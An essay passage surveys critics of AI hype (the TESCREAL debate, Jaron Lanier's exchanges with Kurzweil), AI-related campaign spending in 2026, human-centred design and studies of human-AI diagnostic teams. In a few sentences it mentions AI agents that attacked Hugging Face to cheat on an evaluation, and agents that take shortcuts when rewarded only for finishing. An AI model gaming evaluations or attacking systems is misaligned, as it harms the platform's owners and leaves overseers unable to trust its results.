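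Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay for a magazine with ties to effective altruism, gives the critics more credit. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay it are responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not special, that the future will become very strange very soon, and that intelligence descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and equal laws. Brennan finds the acronym useful for pointing out such shared assumptions to an outsider, but objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman.

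The disagreement between the two camps extended to campaign spending in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums), opposes state regulation of AI. Gage reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the Public First network, which supports binding rules for the leading laboratories. Other groups, which Gage calls AI Populists, drew on tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, and campaigned against politicians friendly to the industry. In all, groups on the industry's side spent $27.9 million and those against it spent $44.4 million.

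Hashim writes that the industry's groups did poorly while the safety groups did very well. Gage's count is less favorable to the safety groups, since the Democrats whom Public First backed won and most of its Republicans lost, in a year when Democrats did well almost everywhere. Both caution against attributing much of the outcome to the money, and Hashim thinks AI did not decide most people's votes. The spending matters more than the results in judging whether this is one movement, because people whom Gebru and Torres place in a single bundle paid for opposing campaigns over whether the government should restrain AI.

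Gebru and Torres answer that factions within a ruling group often fight one another. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, quotes Public First calling the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Much of the money behind that result came from one of the industry's largest companies. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that safety advocates also disagree about whether to persuade developers to stop or to make sure that the most responsible developers stay ahead. The second strategy closely resembles the guardianship that O'Sullivan attacks. The guide to the TESCREAL paper also says that not everyone associated with the movements holds every view in the bundle, so the charge of lumping people together applies more to how Torres and others have used the acronym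 than to the paper itself.

### Who benefits and who decides

Even if the critics are right that talk of superintelligence has enriched its builders, flattered them and hidden the harm they do, superintelligence might still be near. A company that sells flood insurance gains when people expect floods, but its gain doesn't affect whether the river rises. Knowing who profits from a forecast is a good reason to check it more carefully, especially when the forecaster also supplies the data, but finding out whether AI will soon improve itself requires examining AI systems and how research works.

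The belief that AI is about to escape human control has helped Anthropic raise money, and in the nonprofits' lawsuit it now helps Public Citizen ask a judge to shut Anthropic's research down. The belief serves opposing interests, and its usefulness to either side does not show that it is false.

O'Sullivan can accept all this. He writes that his proposals do not depend on whether any kind of superintelligence arrives, because he is asking "who gets to decide what kinds of intelligence we build". He wants workers to have a say in the software that manages them, citizens' assemblies with real authority over facial recognition and predictive policing, and some computing power in public or cooperative ownership. People can decide whether the police should use a neural network without understanding how engineers train one, just as they can argue about roads without understanding combustion. Leo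 XIV, who also worries about concentrated power, reaches a similar view from theology. Those who regard AI as a normal technology that will spread slowly have just as much reason to ask who controls it.

However, the forecast affects what a good answer would be. If AI will change working life over forty years, unions and city councils have time to learn what it does and bargain over it. If a laboratory may set off an intelligence explosion within three years, a citizens' assembly on facial recognition will be discussing the wrong technology, and the urgent decisions will be about what the laboratory may train and who can stop it. O'Sullivan allows for this in his own list, which includes proof of safety before deployment and international limits on the most dangerous research. These are close to what the people he accuses of changing the subject have been asking for.

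For now, the public has more say over whether data centres are built than over the models trained in them. The people who voted against data centres in November could refuse a site in their own county, but no ballot measure there gave them a say in what a company trains at its existing sites.

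## Jaron Lanier's case against treating computers as minds

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and musician who had helped to create virtual reality, was one of the earliest critics of the singularity from inside the computer industry. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) accused his colleagues of holding an eschatology, eight years before Geraci made the comparison in detail. But his main complaint was that people who believe computers are turning into minds design worse software and put up with it.

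Lanier published the essay on Edge, a website where scientists answer one another's arguments. He called it half a manifesto because a full one would also have described the computing he liked. He enjoyed his work and found it fairly easy to design digital tools around people.

### Six beliefs

Lanier gave the name "cybernetic totalism" to the view he opposed. Cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s, studies feedback and control in machines and living things. Lanier admired it as a metaphor, and objected to colleagues who treated it as the only one. He listed six of their beliefs:

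1. Patterns of information are the ultimate and best way to understand reality.
2. People are no more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience does not exist, or does not matter.
4. Something like Darwin's theory of evolution is the best account of all creativity and culture.
5. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the computing power that a given sum buys, will improve the quality of information systems as well as their speed.
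6. Biology and physics will merge with computer science, and computers will soon transform life on Earth, perhaps around 2020. Being human after that will be impossible, or very different from anything people now know.

The sixth belief is the eschatology, and Lanier thought people had to accept the other five before they could believe it. If a person is only a pattern of information, a computer could in principle do whatever a person does. If experience doesn't matter, nothing important sets people apart from computers. But someone would still have to write the first program able to design its own successor, and Lanier saw no evidence that humans could. He thought the totalists were therefore counting on software to evolve by itself, as the fourth belief suggests, and on faster hardware to speed up that evolution.

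Lanier held that the forecast followed almost inevitably from ideas that the biologist Richard Dawkins and the philosopher Daniel Dennett had stated most sharply, and he wondered why neither of them talked about it. He suspected that forecasters confuse the ideal computers of theory with real ones, whose software he thought was not improving along with the hardware.

The six beliefs are less tightly connected than this. Kurzweil rejects the third and still expects the singularity. Someone who believes in immortal souls could expect a machine to design better machines, because the machine would not need to be a person. Uploading, however, depends on the second belief, which is close to patternism. Lanier's objections to the first three beliefs therefore count mainly against the transformation claim, while the claims about timing and self-improvement depend more on the fourth and fifth.

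### The reversed Turing test

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If the judge can't, people usually conclude that the machine has risen to the human level. Lanier pointed out that the human may have sunk to the machine's level instead, and the test can't distinguish these cases because it only compares the two.

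Lanier thought that people behaved stupidly in small ways every day so that simple software could look clever. Americans borrowed money they didn't need because the programs that set their credit ratings gave higher ratings to people with a record of loans. Microsoft Word predicted what its users wanted to type, and almost everyone Lanier asked hated this, but he never met a Microsoft engineer who could turn the feature off completely on Lanier's computer. He argued that people will forgive the faults of such programs if they regard them as early steps towards a mind. If so, not believing in AI has a practical advantage, whether or not a computer could ever be conscious.

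Lanier is right that passing the Turing test doesn't show whether the machine has become smarter or the judge less discerning. His credit example is weaker evidence for the rest of his argument. People who take out a loan to raise their credit score needn't think the scoring program understands them. They do it because a bank will use the score, and they would do the same if a clerk worked it out on a printed form. The example shows that people adapt to whatever has power over them. Microsoft Word is a better example because the belief that matters there is the designer's.

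Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, replied that no machine had passed Turing's test. He had sat on the prize committee of an annual contest that used the test's name, and he said the contest covered only conversations on set subjects. His correction was fair, but it didn't answer Lanier's point about credit ratings, that people can lower themselves to a machine's level without any contest.

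### The circle of empathy

Lanier had often argued with Dennett about experience. Lanier says Dennett called it an illusion that arises because one part of the human machine needs a model of the rest. Lanier answered that an illusion is itself an experience. Neither could settle the matter by measurement, and Lanier compared attempts to prove that a computer could be sentient to attempts to prove that God exists.

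He suggested instead that each person has to draw an imaginary "circle of empathy" around the things that deserve empathy, respect and rights as approximate equals. Things outside the circle matter less. Roughly speaking, liberals want to widen it and conservatives want to shrink it. Because no proof can settle where the circle belongs, Lanier called the choice a matter of faith. He left computers outside for practical, aesthetic and political reasons, but said that his decision ultimately rested on faith. He also doubted that people could recognise a superior machine mind if they met one.

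This admission is surprising from someone who accuses his opponents of dogma, but it is consistent with his complaint that they consider the question closed. It also limits what he can show, because a reader who believes on faith that computers belong inside the circle has little reason to move them out, except Lanier's claim that believing in machine minds leads to bad software.

Kurzweil agreed that experience is real and that science can't detect it directly. But he asked whether Lanier would put neurons inside the circle of empathy, given that computers could already imitate a neuron, and even a substantial cluster of them, in detail. He also quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had called Lanier "a closet Searlean", after John Searle, the philosopher who argued that running a program is not enough to produce understanding. Kurzweil charged that Lanier simply assumed his conclusion,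 which Lanier had more or less said himself when he called it faith. The question about neurons challenges anyone who claims to know that no machine could be conscious. But it doesn't tell people where to draw the circle, because they feel empathy for a person rather than for her cells.

### Replies from Dennett, Dyson and Kurzweil

*cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices* (McCarty, 2000), a post to a discussion group for humanities scholars, quotes two of the answers on Edge. Dennett asked whether Lanier thought the totalists' dream was impossible or feared that it might come true. He offered a reading that combines the two and is probably clearer than Lanier's own statement of his position. On this reading, the totalists are wrong, but people who take them seriously will end up creating something else, which is evil.

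*Re: Jaron Lanier Got Up My Shnoz on AI* (Du Pasquier, 2002) quotes Dennett telling Lanier, elsewhere in the same answer, to "Grow up and do some real criticism". According to Du Pasquier, Dennett also dismissed the hope of soon becoming immortal through cell repair as a foolish fantasy that underestimates how complex life is. Dennett, one of the two thinkers Lanier held most responsible for the earlier beliefs, therefore rejected at least part of the sixth.

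Lanier had joked that a Windows crash would probably save humanity from the robots. George Dyson, a historian of technology, thought that bad code would instead bring the digital world closer to life. He cited a 1956 paper in which von Neumann explained how to build reliable organisms from unreliable components. Living things tolerate faults, and Dyson argued that a digital world full of errors would have to do the same. Kurzweil likewise expected self-organising methods such as neural networks to become complex without becoming brittle. Dyson and Kurzweil were right on this point, since today's language models are neural networks and easily handle misspelt and half-finished instructions.

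Kurzweil also accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", or being so absorbed in current difficulties that one misses where a field is heading. He wrote that in 1985, biochemists who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome doubted that anyone could finish it in fifteen years. He also corrected the dates Lanier had attributed to him, saying he expected $1,000 to buy hardware equal to a human brain by 2020, the software to follow around 2030, and the singularity perhaps in 2040 or 2050.

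Lanier questioned such curves in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000). As a child in the 1960s, he felt that moral progress was speeding up. A graph of 1776, the Civil War, votes for women, civil rights and women's liberation would have shown the circle of empathy heading for a singularity around 1969, which didn't come. He also cited dinosaurs, which grew larger for a long time and then stopped. Kurzweil answered that greater size doesn't always benefit an animal, but cheaper computing always benefits its buyers. His answer explains why people keep trying to make computers cheaper, but not why they should keep succeeding.

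Lanier feared inequality most. He reasoned that if software stayed bad, treatments that stopped ageing would be very expensive to develop, and the richest people might become nearly immortal while everyone else went on dying. Kurzweil replied that information technologies soon become almost free.

Lanier and Kurzweil ended up closer together than the titles of their essays suggest. Lanier wrote that whatever happens "will be the responsibility of individual people who do specific things". Kurzweil agreed that our destiny is in our hands, but he counted our technology as part of "our hands". Lanier thought that talking this way leads people to give up responsibility.

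### From bad software to unpaid work

Lanier returned to the religious comparison in his book *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010). In the excerpt *What Do You Do When the Techies Are Crazier Than the Luddites?*, he suggests that people who expect the singularity soon may stop designing technology to serve humans, just as people who expect the Rapture soon may not bother to fix the problems of this life. His example is again Word, which would suddenly decide that a user was writing an outline. Friends of his at Microsoft had designed such features, and he thought their real function was to spread the idea that computers can understand people better than people understand themselves.

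A simpler explanation is that the designers hoped to save users time but misjudged what they wanted. Believers in the singularity also still make things for people to use. Several of them run companies whose chatbots have a huge number of users, and they lose money if those users leave. Lanier added that the living could never verify either the Rapture or the singularity. This is true only of versions of the singularity in which everyone is uploaded or killed, since living people can check whether AI is speeding up science.

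In the following decade Lanier shifted his emphasis from annoying software to unpaid work. Translation programs learn from the work of human translators, but the profits go to whoever runs the computers. In a 2014 conversation on Edge, he compared this to telling people that they are building pyramids for a god when the pyramids are for an elite.

Lanier developed the economic argument with Glen Weyl, an economist and fellow Microsoft researcher. In *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology*, Weyl and Lanier (2020) point out that "nanotechnology" refers to an objective scale, whereas "AI" covers whatever tasks people consider intelligent. Software that alters faces in photographs was called "image processing" fifteen years earlier. When a program tells cats from dogs, they prefer to say that people supplied the examples that define the difference, rather than that a machine has learned to see.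 They object to the ideology that technologies designed by a small elite can and should become independent of most of humanity and eventually replace it. They argue that this ideology also does harm because companies treat people's data as payment for free services instead of as work, and investors favour automation over tools that help people provide services to one another.

Weyl and Lanier wrote that AI can do without human data only on a narrow class of problems that people can define precisely, such as chess and parts of science and mathematics, and that even there humans working with AI usually beat AI alone. The first claim has held up fairly well, since the models that now prove theorems first learned from an immense amount of human writing. The second has held up poorly, at least in mathematics, where OpenAI's model produced hundreds of papers on open problems. Weyl and Lanier also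 called the replacement of people "a mirage", partly because AI depends on them, but a machine that depends on people's past writing can still do their jobs.

*There Is No A.I.* (2023), which Lanier wrote for the *New Yorker* after the release of GPT-4, gives the fullest version of his alternative. He asks readers to think of AI as a tool rather than a creature, and of a large language model as a form of social collaboration, like a much bigger Wikipedia mashed together using statistics. He says nobody can be sure whether the software has a mind, and we are free to classify it as something else. He still thinks people could use the tool badly enough to cause human extinction.

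Lanier calls his proposal "data dignity". When a model produced something valuable, the system would trace the people whose work had most influenced the result. If a father asked for an animated film of his children among talking cats in an oil-painted world, the system might identify certain painters, cat portraitists, voice actors and writers, who would receive credit and perhaps money. Unions, guilds or new "data trusts" would bargain for them. Lanier prefers this to a universal basic income, which he thinks would put everyone on the dole and tempt bad people to seize control of the payments. According to *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration* (Boran, 2026), he still held this view in 2026 and said that data "doesn't come from angels".

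If a company shared $10 billion a year equally among a billion people whose writing it had used, each would get only $10. Lanier proposes starting with the few people who mattered most to a particular result, which would give them a real income and most people nothing. He grants that data dignity will probably never support a whole society. It could still be fair to the painters, whose claim to payment doesn't depend on everyone else having one.

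Lanier also wants to use tracing to explain what models do. If a chatbot turned manipulative, its owners might learn that it had drawn on a particular soap opera, and could then adjust the data. This would help with a borrowed style or plot, but less with the agent that attacked Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation, since a list of the texts it had learned from would not show why it cheated on that occasion.

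### Does a human-like machine win too much trust?

Psychologists can test Lanier's practical claim that people who see a mind in a computer will accept worse results from it. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, ran two experiments in which people chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first, 1,100 people in ten countries talked to it for about four minutes. About 68% then rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% rated it as conscious. But when they explained in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. More mentioned how the conversation flowed (32%) or how quickly it answered (22.5%).

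The second experiment involved 2,400 people in six countries who knew they were talking to a language model. Some got a plain version with a robot symbol and a factual tone, while others got one with a human name, emojis, uneven response times and a warm manner. People rated the warmer version 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.52), but they did not find it significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious. The researchers also measured trust, using a questionnaire and a game played for real money, and found that a design that increased trust in one country could reduce it in another.

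These results are evidence against the idea that people always trust a friendlier chatbot more. They are weaker evidence about misplaced trust, because the conversations were on harmless subjects and trusting a chatbot that gives good answers is not a mistake.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to Lanier's claim, because the researchers looked at how people use faulty answers. In November 2024 they assigned 470 Americans without a background in computing to watch either a roughly five-minute video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or no video. Participants then rated how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired. Those who had seen the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups.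 The machine and tool videos did not change these beliefs.

Nine months later the team repeated the experiment with 604 people and added a task in which they looked up facts with a model's help. The people who had seen the machine video were less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. This gives Lanier's case some support, since describing a model as a machine made people more careful with it. But the video had not lowered their belief in the model's mental capacities, so it probably worked in some other way, perhaps by showing them how such systems make mistakes.

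Other research is divided. *Personality over Precision* (2025) cites earlier findings that people forgive a chatbot's errors more readily when it seems human, and that conversational systems encourage people to rely on them even when the systems are wrong. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Shaw and Nave in which faulty AI advice made people less accurate than they were without AI. Consulting the AI also made them more confident, even when it led them to the wrong answer. Shaw and Nave did not test whether human-like features caused these effects. People may simply trust a fluent answer, much as they trust a satnav without thinking of it as a person.

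### When AI writes the code

In 2000 Lanier doubted that people could write software that writes better software, and he was equally sceptical of leaving it to evolution. AI systems now write much of the world's new code. Lanier himself has since described two benefits of AI that he once expected belief in AI to prevent. In USC Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down*, he grants that AI has made programming less tedious and programmers more productive. In his 2023 essay, he wrote that AI might end the brittleness that forces people to adapt to computers, for example by letting a website rearrange itself for a colour-blind user.

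The reversed Turing test also explains less than it used to. Turing's judge relies on impressions, and a judge can become less demanding. But whether a program passes its tests or a proof checker accepts a proof doesn't depend on anyone's impressions, so AI can succeed at this kind of work without people lowering their standards. Lanier's explanation still applies where people are the judges, as when they decide whether a report is well argued or a chatbot is a good friend. It can also apply to code. An engineer who sees that a program passed its tests and approves it without understanding it has lowered her standards in a way the tests can't show.

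Lanier also foresaw that some causes of bad software might persist "even if non-human agents were writing the code". Making a program easy for the next programmer to change takes time, so people in a hurry take shortcuts that somebody else has to deal with later. An AI agent rewarded only for finishing the current task has the same reason to take them.

Lanier's advice to think of AI as a tool works better for assigning blame than for predicting behaviour. OpenAI's staff chose to build and run the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and calling the agents creatures would not excuse anyone. But an engineer who expected them to behave like a hammer would have been badly prepared. Dennett distinguished between explaining a system by its mechanism, by its purpose and by its intentions, and Chen and colleagues based their three videos on this distinction. An engineer can ask what an agent is trying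 to do, in order to guard against it, without trusting what it tells her or putting it inside her circle of empathy. Lanier tends to treat these attitudes as parts of a single belief, but people can hold them separately.

Lanier predicted in 2000 that if hardware kept improving and software stayed mediocre, almost everyone alive would eventually be looking after computers, on "a planet of helpdesks". He thought this might at least bring full employment. But AI that can write code can also repair it, so this work may need far fewer people than he expected. More people would then depend on something like the payments for data he has proposed, which he doubts could support everyone.

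## Human-centred design principles

Lanier's half-manifesto left out the kind of computing he liked, but engineers had been describing something close to it since 1960. They wanted computers that extend what people can do, rather than machines that can operate without people. Their approach is now called human-centred design, which means designing technology around the needs, abilities and control of the people who use it or are affected by it. It mainly challenges the value claim, because a human-centred designer can expect superintelligence soon, late or never and still think that engineers should build something else.

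### Three founders and a standard

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by looking things up, converting figures and plotting graphs. In his 1960 paper "Man-Computer Symbiosis", he proposed that computers do this work while people set the goals and judge the results. He conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, but he thought the years before that, whether ten or five hundred, should be the most creative in human history.

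Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory later invented the computer mouse, set out a programme for "augmenting human intellect" in 1962. He treated a person's language, tools, methods and training as one system, and wanted to improve the whole system so that people could understand and solve complicated problems.

Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was alarmed when people confided in ELIZA, a simple program he wrote in the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers ought not to do certain jobs, such as a judge's or a therapist's, even if they could. Licklider and Engelbart had promised that people would get better results with computers, but Weizenbaum's objection would hold even if computers got better results without people.

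Most early programmers used the machines they built, so they gave little thought to ease of use. Gorichanaz (2024) recounts in *Toward Humanity-Centered Design without Hubris* that by the 1960s makers and users were increasingly different people, and a research field grew up to make computers usable. In 1985 John Gould and Clayton Lewis gave the field three rules: study the users and their tasks early, measure how people perform with the system, and keep revising it.

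The international standard for human-centred design, ISO 9241-210, dates from 2010 and had a revision in 2019. It has six principles:

- The design rests on an explicit understanding of users, tasks and environments.
- Users take part throughout design and development.
- User-centred evaluation drives and refines the design.
- The process is iterative.
- The design addresses the whole user experience.
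- The design team includes multidisciplinary skills and perspectives.

The standard uses "human-centred" rather than "user-centred" because a system can also affect people who never use it. But its principles cover how designers work and don't specify how much they should automate. A company could follow all six while building software that lets one clerk do the work of twenty, as long as it designed the software carefully for the remaining clerk.

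### Automation and control on separate scales

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has done the most to describe what human-centred AI should look like. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, a 2026 review, calls his work the fullest modern version of Engelbart's vision.

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) puts automation and human control on separate axes, so that a system can have a lot of both. He thinks it is a mistake to treat them as a trade-off, as a scale published by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978 does. At level 1 of that scale, the person does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 10 it acts by itself and ignores the person. Each increase in automation on the scale reduces human control, and the car industry's levels of self-driving have the same form.

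A phone camera is his most convincing example. It sets the focus and aperture and corrects for shaking hands and difficult light. The photographer previews the picture, touches the screen to focus on something else, and edits the result afterwards. The phone does far more than a film camera did and also gives the photographer more control.

Shneiderman reserves the combination of high automation and high human control for complicated tasks that people do not yet understand well and that vary from case to case. An airbag, by contrast, needs high automation and almost no human control, because nobody has time to decide. Playing the piano needs the opposite, since the point is to do it oneself. Clocks and mousetraps have little of either.

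Designers can also automate too much or leave too much to human control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), an overview of the field, calls these errors over-automation and over-control. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. The manual did not mention the software, and Boeing had not trained pilots to switch it off. Two of the aircraft crashed. To illustrate the danger of too much human control, Shneiderman points to the safeguards that engineers already build against human error. For example, a pilot can engage reverse thrust only when a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

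Ben Shneiderman calls his rules for interfaces the Prometheus Principles. Interfaces should be consistent, so that users can form, express and revise their intentions. They should continuously display the objects and actions that matter. Actions should be rapid, incremental and reversible. The system should give informative feedback on each action, show progress while it works, and report when it has finished.

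In his 2022 book *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman added four pairs of metaphors. Engineers who want to imitate people tend to use the first metaphor in each pair, and he would like them to use the second more.

| Common metaphor | Shneiderman's alternative | Example of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent agent | Supertool | A phone camera |
| Teammate | Tele-bot, a machine that a person operates from a distance | A surgical robot |
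| Assured autonomy | Control centre | Air-traffic control |
| Social robot | Active appliance | A dishwasher |

He allows designers to combine the two columns, and a supertool may contain the same algorithms as an agent. But he insists that computers are not teammates, because a teammate can share the blame for a mistake. When a computer is treated as a tool, responsibility stays with the people who make and use it.

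Shneiderman is right that automation and control can rise together, as they do for a photographer with one picture to look at, but this is harder when the machine makes decisions faster than anyone can review them. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading programs that could destabilise a market before any trader reacts, which would make the trader's authority meaningless. People can still control such a system by setting its limits beforehand and watching it from something like a control centre, but they no longer control individual trades.

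### A diagnostic assistant designed twice

A hospital that wants to replace as much of the doctor's work as possible could buy a diagnostic system for its emergency department. When a woman arrives with chest pain and shortness of breath, the system reads her records, questions her through a tablet, orders the tests and diagnoses a blood clot in the lung. The doctor, who has forty other patients waiting, sees the diagnosis, a recommended drug and an "approve" button. The doctor still makes the final decision, which is level 5 of the old scale, but to disagree responsibly she would have to repeat work the system has already done. She will probably approve the recommendation, and after a few years she may be less able to diagnose patients herself.

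A team following the human-centred principles would first spend time in the department with doctors, nurses and patients. It might learn that the doctors need more help with rare complaints than with common ones, and that patients tell nurses things they don't enter on a tablet.

In the resulting design, the doctor enters her own leading diagnosis before she sees the AI's, so that if the two agree, she has more reason to trust the diagnosis. The screen then ranks the possible diagnoses and shows the evidence for and against each. If she adds that the pain began after a fall, the ranking updates immediately. She can cancel a blood test until someone draws the blood. Like Shneiderman's pilots, she also faces guards, which stop her from prescribing a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy or sending the patient home without ruling out the clot. When she and the AI disagree, a scan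 resolves the disagreement. She later learns the confirmed diagnosis and whether she or the AI was closer, and a hospital team reviews the records of hundreds of such cases.

Shneiderman discusses a similar case, a pump that gives patients pain relief. In his preferred version, the patient squeezes a trigger for more, software chooses a suitable dose, limits prevent an overdose, and a control centre monitors hundreds of pumps.

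*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists questions that designers of partnerships between people and AI should answer, including who is better at each task, when people and AI should judge independently before comparing conclusions, and when a physical test should decide between them. The aim is to do more than keep a human "ceremonially 'in the loop'", like a doctor who only presses an approve button.

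The second assistant is slower and costs more to build. Whether it also makes better diagnoses is a question for experiments.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Researchers compare how well a person, an AI, and the two together score on the same task. They call the result augmentation if the combination beats the person alone, and synergy if it beats both the person alone and the AI alone. A hospital that cares only about accuracy should look for synergy, since without it the better of the two alone would be at least as accurate.

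*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. On average, humans working with AI outperformed humans alone by 0.64, but did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

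The average combines two opposite results. People and AI together beat either alone by 0.46 when the people were better than the AI at the start, but adding a person lowered the score by 0.54 when the AI was better.

In one team's experiments, which used the same design for two tasks, people with an AI's advice did worse than the AI alone at one task and better at the other. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

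In more than 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. This resembles the first diagnostic assistant more than the second. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance. Those combinations did better than either alone by 0.22 on average, but with so few results, this could easily be due to chance. Creative tasks, such as writing, also looked more promising than choosing from a list of options.

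Another possible explanation for the poor results is that people had no chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that most of the studies had overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their answers were right. When participants received both this feedback and explanations from the AI, the human and AI together tended to outperform either alone. When they received explanations without feedback, the pair tended to do worse than the better of the two alone. This tentatively supports showing the doctor the confirmed diagnosis, since without it a persuasive explanation may only make her trust the AI when it is wrong.

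*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the 2024 analysis mostly covered older systems that sort things into categories. So Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated it for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI's own score, combinations did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Results were better where people and AI divided the work, but those studies may have differed in other ways too.

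The new analysis itself divided the work between people and AI. The three researchers set the rules, and AI agents searched 15,495 records, chose the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers then checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they admit is a small check.

Some newer results are more encouraging. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), 667 people answered questions with GPT-4o or with Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. People with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They also improved on questions the AI couldn't answer by itself, so they were not just copying its answers. But both models date from 2024, and a person has less to add to the far stronger models of late 2026.

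Medicine offers some of the best evidence for combining people and AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both doctors and AI models were more accurate than doctors or AI alone, because the doctors and the models made different mistakes that partly cancelled out. A less accurate doctor can therefore improve the group's answer if her errors are unlike the AI's. This supports counting her opinion, but not necessarily giving her the final say.

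### When the AI is much better than the doctor

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act like a panel of doctors, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. The study used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system found the right diagnosis in 83% of them. Physicians with textbooks and online references found it in 36%, and those without them found it in 22%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

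Microsoft published an earlier version of the test in 2025. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, the 21 doctors in that version scored about 20% and could not consult textbooks, search engines or colleagues. The 2026 study partly addresses the complaint that this restriction was unfair. References helped the doctors, but the system still led by 47 points, down from 61.

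The physicians were generalists working alone. Such cases normally go to specialists or teams, and a specialist team would surely have done better than 36%. But the emergency cases are closer to a generalist's ordinary work, and the gap there was 33 points. The patients were simulated, and the study did not measure whether anyone would have recovered sooner.

Microsoft compared its system with physicians, so the scores don't measure how well a physician would do with the system's help. A simple calculation suggests that she would find it hard to improve on the AI by overruling it. If her mistakes and the AI's were unrelated, then in 100 of the difficult cases the AI would be wrong in 17, and she would be right in about six of those. She would be wrong in about 53 of the 83 that the AI got right. Giving her the final say would therefore improve accuracy only if she were almost nine times as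 likely to insist on her own diagnosis when it was right as when it was wrong. In reality, she and the AI would probably find many of the same cases hard, so she would be able to correct even fewer of its mistakes.

The second design avoids some of this problem because disagreement leads to a scan instead of a veto. It also gives the doctor work that the study left out, such as examining the patient and noticing that she is frightened or has not mentioned something. This work could improve the AI's diagnosis even if the doctor should rarely overrule it.

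### Better results and the right to decide

Keeping people in charge improves results when they are better at the task than the AI, and perhaps when each does a separate part. When the AI is clearly better at a decision and a person can overrule it, results have usually been worse than the AI's alone. Anyone who defends human control only because it improves accuracy will therefore have to give it up for one task after another as AI improves.

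People can also have a right to control a decision. A patient may refuse an operation even if the surgeon is correct that she would live longer with it, and she would keep that right however accurate the advice was. Weizenbaum made this kind of argument against computer judges, and Leo's demand that decisions about life and freedom stay under human oversight is similar.

However, the right belongs most clearly to the patient. If she wants to follow the AI's diagnosis and her doctor overrules it, the doctor has reduced her control over her treatment. The principle that a human should decide doesn't specify which human, so a professional's veto needs a separate justification.

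One such justification is safety. Average accuracy does not show how a system fails, and a faulty update could make an AI wrong at once in every hospital that uses it. Doctors who can stop it would limit the damage. But they need diagnostic skills to notice the fault, and they may lose those skills if the AI makes the diagnoses every day. Shneiderman acknowledges this difficulty and doesn't claim to have solved it.

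There is also a human-centred case for letting AI work alone. In the Ukrainian news report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Syzov, 2026), Dominic King, a vice-president at Microsoft AI, said the biggest problem in health care is the growing gap between demand for medical expertise and its supply. King has a product to promote, but the shortage is real. For people who can't get an appointment, the design that starts from their needs may be an AI that works without a doctor.

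### Which humans, and how much of the centre

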